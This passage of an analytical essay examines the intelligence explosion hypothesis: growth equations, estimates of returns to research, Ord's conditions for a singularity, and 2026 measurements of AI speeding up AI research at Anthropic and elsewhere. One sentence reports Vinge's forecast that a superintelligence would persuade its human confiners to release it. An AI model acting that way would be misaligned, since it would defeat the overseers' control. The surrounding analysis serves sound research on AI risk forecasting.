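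Thorstad also uses the difficulty of finding ideas against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the speed of a system's improvement by dividing the design effort applied to it by the difficulty of improving it. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. This requires the difficulty to fall as intelligence rises, which Bostrom supports with Moore's law, assuming that chip progress came from a roughly constant research effort. Thorstad points out that this effort actually rose 18-fold, but he goes too far when he concludes that the difficulty rose. Bostrom measures difficulty per unit of improvement, not per percentage point, and on that measure it fell steeply, because each engineer was adding far more transistors to a chip by 2014 than in 1971.

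Thorstad also objects that growth in transistor counts is not the same as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a comparison of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in each.

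Walsh's point about scales also applies here, this time in the advocates' favor. Each extra 400 points on the chess rating scale multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that AI capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly over time, but that result also depends on the units of the benchmark scores. Because the choice of units changes the shape of a performance curve, neither side can establish much from that shape.

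A better reply is that more computing power can run more AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that AI systems run in parallel are identical, whereas each person a company hires brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini responded by imagining a talented researcher called Ava. A company hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain and develop new ideas. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a company staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with the same blind spots everywhere, and doubted that running five copies of ChatGPT would make the final ideas five times as good.

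This disagreement affects whether the loop speeds up or fades. Suppose that twice as many copies produce only 41% more progress, which is what Jones's equation gives when λ is 0.5. In the earlier example, where each doubling of efficiency took 1.5 times as much research as the last, each doubling would then take 6% longer than the one before, so the loop that accelerated with perfect copying would slowly fade. Developers could reduce the overlap in the copies' work by training copies differently, but nobody knows by how much.

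Thorstad's third reason for doubt is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't speed up, the whole becomes only ten times faster. In AI, the slow part might be building chip factories or power stations. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but his example shows only that it would limit the speed. Ten times the normal speed is still a decade of progress in a year, and the limit rises to a hundred times if the slow part shrinks to 1%.

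Davidson and Halperin's *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models how research in each sector of the economy feeds into the others. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and people who expect bottlenecks doubt that the last tasks will be quick to automate.

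Physical resources are a related problem. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly risks overheating, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to the physical limits of intelligence. An explosion would have to stop at those limits, but they don't determine how far it would get first. Better algorithms can also run on existing chips. Still, Thorstad's objection doesn't depend on an absolute limit, because even a temporary shortage takes time to get around. His objection is strong against Bostrom's fastest scenario, in which superintelligence arrives within minutes, hours or days, but much weaker against one that takes several years.

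Finally, Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He considers it unlikely on its face that growth will continue until machines are as far above people as people are above mice, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough. This seems fair, although his own transistor figures show that growth across many orders of magnitude has happened in computing.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's objections do little to weaken that claim, but he would dispute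 how worrying it is, because a slower rise in capabilities gives rival projects more time to compete and society more time to react.

### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument and added that the future after such an explosion would be hard to predict. In a 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Technological singularity*, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test every change in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and he expected machines to outpace people by a similar margin. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most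 careful extrapolations soon led to something they could not imagine.

Speed alone would not create such a wall, because people could eventually follow the reasoning of a mind like theirs that ran faster. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" and distinguishes it from a stronger kind. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. If machines differ from people as people differ from dogs, people cannot work out what the machines will think of.

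Even so, some things about such minds remain predictable. Known physics would limit how much energy they could collect and how fast they could send signals, and Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Incentives also make some behavior predictable. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, almost any AI with goals would have a reason to improve itself, because a more capable system is more likely to achieve them. Vinge himself makes forecasts of this kind, predicting that a mind thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would find a way to persuade them to release it, and that competition would defeat any ban on building one. Such reasoning gives only a broad outline, since someone might correctly predict that a superintelligence would seek more energy without knowing how it would use that energy.

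In March 1993, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023 without a machine that most people would call generally superhuman. AI has since surpassed human experts in some areas. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the Linux kernel. But they write that human-level general intelligence is still to come. Vinge therefore missed his main date, but superhuman intelligence could still arrive by his outer limit of 2030.

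This is a better record than that of most early forecasters. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century. Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, but hardware kept improving.

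AI researchers used to expect a longer wait. Thorstad cites two surveys from 2016. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050 in one and within 40 years in the other. These answers concern only Chalmers's first premise. Thorstad also cites surveys from 2011 to 2022 on the explosion itself, and describes the researchers who endorse the hypothesis as a "nontrivial minority". All these surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

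## When self-improvement would accelerate and when it would fade

If AI does the research, better software increases the supply of researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Jones's equation gives a simple condition for which effect is stronger.

### AI researchers in Jones's equation

Let C be the computing power available for research and A the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing. If AI does all the research, the total amount of labour is

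L = CA

Twice as many chips run twice as many AI researchers, and so does software that needs half as much computing for each one. Jones's equation was dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where λ captures the losses from working in parallel and β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, this is the basic growth law with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is less than β.

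Researchers usually state the condition in terms of the returns to research, r, which is how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of total research effort. When research effort grows steadily, r equals λ/β, so the conditions r > 1, λ > β and p > 1 are equivalent.

The table works through two cases with the same β of 0.8. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
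|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Returns to research r | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | 23% longer |
| First four doublings (months) | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 |
| Efficiency after four years | Infinite on paper | About 32 times the start |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both columns, which differ only in how much AI researchers duplicate each other's work. That is why the argument about a company staffed by copies of one researcher matters so much.

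In this model the number of researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord treats it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Even before research is fully automated, r can be estimated from data on human research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson (2025) collected such estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Most came from Epoch AI, which measured effort in image recognition by the number of researchers in the field.

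| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the crudest. It compares a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Of these fields, image recognition is closest to frontier AI, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even that estimate is consistent with self-improvement that fades.

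Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures. Efficiency measures miss both the improvements that developers make after training and new abilities, and either omission might mean that the true r is up to twice as high. This led to a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they cut to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would stay fixed. The adjustments are rough judgements, and they affect the estimate about as much as the data do.

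Progress depends heavily on the value of r. Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and ignore losses from parallel work. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and on paper infinitely many doublings fit into less than three months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but even this fading loop would multiply software efficiency about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare that gain, very roughly, with recent yearly progress from software, chips and spending combined.

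The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because at the physical limit of what a given set of chips can do, extra research achieves nothing and r is zero. How far an explosion gets depends on how much room there is to improve before that limit when it starts. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that there is a 60% chance of it compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten.

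Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) is more sceptical of the whole method. Estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models all leave a substantial chance that r is above 1, but they rest on weak data and a model that may not fit AI research. One reason for doubt is that AI research requires more than labour.

### Experiments, training runs and data

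AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. All the historical estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If the extra hardware caused some of the progress in those years, the estimates are too high for a self-improvement loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

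Suppose, as an extreme case, that experiments alone set the pace of research and that a useful experiment always takes the same amount of raw computing. Then a fixed stock of chips runs the same number of experiments every month, however many AI researchers there are. Better software no longer increases research effort, p drops to 1 − β, and progress fades for any β above zero. But if better software proportionally reduces the computing each experiment needs, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of experiments, and the original condition returns.

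So a lot depends on whether small experiments remain informative. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also expect AI researchers to waste fewer experiments by catching bugs beforehand and stopping a run once the answer is clear. Some research needs little computing power, such as work on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

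The best evidence that self-improvement would fade is that most past gains in training efficiency depended on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain in training efficiency of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If algorithms improve mainly because training runs get bigger, progress should slow sharply once hardware stops growing.

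Cunningham and colleagues suggest, less pessimistically, that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for other kinds of algorithms. The historical record can't settle this, because nobody at the frontier has tried to make progress without more chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

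Training time is a separate obstacle. The largest models take months to train, so if each cycle of self-improvement requires training a new one, each cycle takes at least that long. Developers could avoid some of this delay by improving existing models without retraining them. They could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a training run can take a third as long and still produce a model with ten times the effective compute.

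Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. In Davidson's simulations, if training runs initially last 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long, and more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. If they initially last 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and more than seven months with the same exception.

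Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* reaches a similar conclusion about data. Developers currently get good training data from human writing and experts, but neither can supply examples of better-than-human work. AI would have to produce those examples itself, which would take time. Reinforcement learning can already produce them in some areas, since a system that learns by trial and error may find better solutions than any person has.

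### When people still do part of the research

The equation L = CA applies only if AI does everything. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even though the number of people and chips stays the same. It multiplies three quantities:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

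A "response" here is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. If AI does all the research and effort rises in step with efficiency, the two responses multiply to 1, so self-improvement accelerates when r is above 1, the familiar condition. While people still do much of the work, better AI adds less to total research effort, so self-improvement accelerates only if r is higher than that.

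Cunningham and colleagues estimated r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On these figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9%, even when they accepted engineers' generous reports of their productivity, but noted that it was rising.

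Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, which would cause "growth spurts" that end when the other parts become the bottleneck. They also think acceleration is initially more likely in narrow abilities with easily checked results, such as optimising code, than in the broader abilities that matter to most of the economy.

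Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If L = CA, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and separates progress in capability, the share of these tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much AI gets done on them per unit of computing.

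The loop accelerates only if the returns to research are above 1 for both capability and efficiency, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, for example, the other 10% limit research to ten times the human-only pace when no task can substitute for another, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. Tadepalli's preferred assumption allows some substitution and puts the limit at about 370 times that pace. Only a rise in capability can lift the limit. But if capability rises without efficiency, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

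| | Central estimate of returns | 95% range | Simulations with returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The capability estimate comes from the time horizon, a measure devised by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

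The 49% depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The wide disagreement about efficiency growth matters more, because efficiency is the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. Estimates run from about 9% a year, counting only improvements that don't depend on scale, to about 220%, based on the falling price of running AI models. Research staff at leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so these estimates imply returns of 0.1 and 1.4.

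Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, a requirement that would make acceleration harder. It counts better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency, which could make acceleration look harder than it is. Both papers estimate returns close to 1, but they use some of the same data, and neither is precise enough to show whether the returns to AI research are above or below 1.

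### Solomonoff's four years

If r stays above 1, the equations reach infinity at a finite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of this in 1985, which Ord uses as a simple example. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI takes over all the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

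2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

Computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

Solomonoff's model doesn't account for chip improvements getting harder to find, but this makes little difference. If β is 0.2, as Jones estimates for chips, and λ is 1, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of half as long, and the model reaches infinity after 4.7 years instead of 4. A much bigger problem is that the tenth doubling in Solomonoff's model takes only a day and a half. In that time, someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

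The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to grow exponentially to produce a singularity. Suppose the time each generation takes is inversely proportional to the speed of its machines. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the times are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which never add up to more than about 1.64. If it is only n times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

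### Why a singularity needs ever shorter loops

In a differential equation such as Jones's, every improvement feeds back into research at once. Real AI systems can't help with research until someone has built them, so capability rises in steps. Ord therefore concentrates on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, and proves that a singularity requires two things:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
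- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite too. If instead the gains add up to a finite total, capability can never exceed that total plus its starting level. So a singularity is possible only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

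If both conditions hold and the generation times add up to four years, capability passes every finite level before the end of year 4, which is what a singularity means. Because the gains add up to infinity, a finite number of loops is enough to pass any given level, however high, and those loops all finish within the four years.

Huge gains per loop therefore can't produce a singularity if the loops don't get shorter. If every loop takes a year and squares the system's capability, a system that starts at 10 reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but its capability is still finite at every date. If the loops shorten quickly, however, even tiny gains are enough. Adding one unit per loop produces a singularity in Solomonoff's four years, because infinitely many loops fit into that time.

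The theorem also shows an error in a claim by Eth and Davidson, who write that training runs could approach zero duration as long as each is somewhat faster than the last. Runs that shorten by ever smaller amounts need not approach zero, and even runs that do may not produce a singularity. For example, if the nth run takes 12/n months, the runs last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months and so on towards zero, but there is no singularity because their total length is infinite.

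In practice, each loop probably has some minimum length. Suppose that the loops take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, that no loop can take less than one month, and that each one doubles capability. The table shows when each loop finishes, with and without the minimum.

| Loop | Capability (start = 1) | Finished, no minimum | Finished, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | Month 22.5 | Month 22.5 |
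| 5 | 32 | Month 23.25 | Month 23.5 |
| 6 | 64 | Month 23.6 | Month 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours before the end of month 24 | Month 28.5 |
| 20 | About 1 million | A minute before the end of month 24 | Month 38.5 |

Without a minimum loop time, capability becomes infinite after exactly two years. If each loop must take at least a month, five loops finish in the first two years and twelve finish each year after that. Growth is then exponential, with no singularity, but capability still multiplies about 4,000-fold every year, so the difference may matter little to a government trying to keep up.

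Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each loop of self-improvement must take. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites its own scaffolding, but they improve such a small part of the system that they soon run out of gains. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI could shorten these times a lot, but probably not to zero.

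### Ord's phases of an explosion

If generation times have a minimum and each loop multiplies capability by about the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases:

1. Before AI contributes much, people improve it at a roughly exponential rate.
2. As AI takes over the research, the loops get shorter and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
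4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Growth in the third phase is exponential only if each loop multiplies capability by the same factor. Under Jones's equation with r above 1, the percentage gain from each loop would keep rising even if loops still took a month. Growth would then be faster than exponential, though the minimum loop time would still prevent a singularity. With r below 1, the percentage gains would shrink, and growth would become slower than exponential before capability reached any ceiling.

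An intelligence explosion could also stop well below the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach a point where they can't be improved further, or the available training data might lack the information needed for some skills. Flaws in the AI system that started the explosion could also stall it. So one explosion might end at a much lower level than another.

People living through the second phase would struggle to predict what came next. If monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, it never becomes infinite, even though the early figures look like the approach to a singularity. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached yet. An r above 1 today is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion.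 Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, since these show how much shorter the loop is getting.

### Measures that can reach infinity

A singularity on a graph need not be a dramatic event. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes grows tenfold each time and becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes. But the same improvement only raises the share of tasks it gets right from 99% to 99.9%, 99.99% and finally 100%. Perfect reliability on a fixed set of tasks is also ordinary, since a pocket calculator can achieve it.

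METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. If it went to infinity, AI could do the sorts of computer tasks in METR's tests, at any length, without failing. Such a system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity, and another system might be able to do much harder tasks. Tadepalli's model partly avoids the problem by converting the time horizon into a share of research tasks, which can't exceed 100%.

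Effective compute has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at every field where no program can do that. The efficiency A in Jones's equation could therefore grow without limit while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

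## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Historical estimates of r can't show whether self-improvement would accelerate, partly because they come from years when people did nearly all the research. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the research for evaluators to look directly at whether AI was improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup AI itself had caused.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

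The most detailed of these studies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the nonprofit that devised the time horizon, had staff inside the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR had only restricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

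The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

That result depends on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were included, and that the public models alone fit a different pattern, in which progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

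| Version of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the newest internal ones | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with them | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3–3 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Either way, the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

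METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would then have raised the pace 1.7-fold, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when it began in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

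Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing this evidence could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR also had not reached a conclusion on how Anthropic divided computing power between capabilities and safety when Anthropic dropped the planned check of this.

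Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for observed or expected progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the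 threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Trials, code and the share of work done by AI

The cleanest way to measure a speed-up is a trial in which the same people work with and without AI. METR has run one with software developers, but by February 2026 the trial had largely stopped giving reliable results. METR (2026) reported that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

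Anthropic's researchers were producing about eight times as much code as before, and in a July note METR (2026) estimated how much this would increase their research output. If a researcher used to spend half the working day coding, a standard economic formula implies that total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else.

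Surveys of staff are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures on how much AI research and development AI itself does. Its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

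If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, because some of the work AI now does may be work nobody would have bothered with before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

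### Time horizons on tests and at work

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It originally doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for more recent models it has doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days, which is between these two figures.

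Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators can estimate a model's time horizon only if their tests include tasks that the model often fails. As models improve, those tasks get longer, and having human experts do them for comparison costs more.

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks that the horizon was misleading. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the test results with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. By his conversion from the capabilities index, the best models in September should have managed tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When he uses each company's own models instead of the best ones,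 the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

Part of the gap may come from the 80% standard. Tests contain only tasks that somebody can do, but people at work also ask for things that turn out to be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests of a given length are impossible, no AI system can succeed at 80% of them. Anthropic may also be well ahead of the two companies that published data. Even so, a 33-fold gap would take a lot of impossible requests to explain, and Naam is probably right that test scores greatly overstate what AI can do unaided in a real research project.

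### A year of progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues also calculate what might happen once AI does all of the research. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI, which put r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stays in that range and nothing else slows progress, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

The equation from the previous section shows how much this depends on r. Suppose that AI researchers lose nothing by working in parallel, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that software efficiency is tripling every year when full automation arrives.

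| r | Each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Years this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 20 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 7 | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, only the top of the range gives a time close to a year and a half. A faster start would shorten all three times. At the bottom of the range, software would have to become a million times more efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and it might reach the limits of the hardware first. Ho and Whitfill also have doubts about the method behind their estimates.

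Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the evidence on computing power "mixed", because nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and they found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They also write that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. The five-week figure is best read as showing that such a speed is consistent with the data, which also allow much slower outcomes.

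### Why a doubled pace may not keep rising

AI could speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. A tool that doubled every researcher's output and then never improved would raise growth only temporarily, just as a one-off increase in the number of researchers would. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI has to keep adding research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

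METR's main estimate compares two periods, so it can't by itself show whether the pace rose once or keeps rising. Steady growth can also look like acceleration when an analyst combines things that grow at different rates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger share of the total, as faster-growing parts do in Hanson's account of economic history.

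Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that the acceleration could well compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more:

1. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which have not sped up. Better software therefore has to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
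2. Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. After months of faster progress the easy ideas are gone, so the gain in labour must by now be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. A team of ten would get less done than this researcher, because its members have to coordinate. If AI keeps improving at the new pace and each improvement speeds researchers up again, superintelligence would arrive within a year, according to a simple extrapolation.

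The tenfold figure roughly matches the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally, but this is weak support given METR's own criticism of staff surveys. METR's calculation from code suggests a lower figure. Cotra's steps, applied in reverse, convert a 2.8-fold gain in labour into a 1.7-fold speedup in software progress and a speedup of only 1.3 to 1.5 times in total progress. This estimate doesn't refute Cotra, because it leaves out help with tasks other than coding and any gains since July, but it is consistent with the figure of 1.4 that METR found across all developers.

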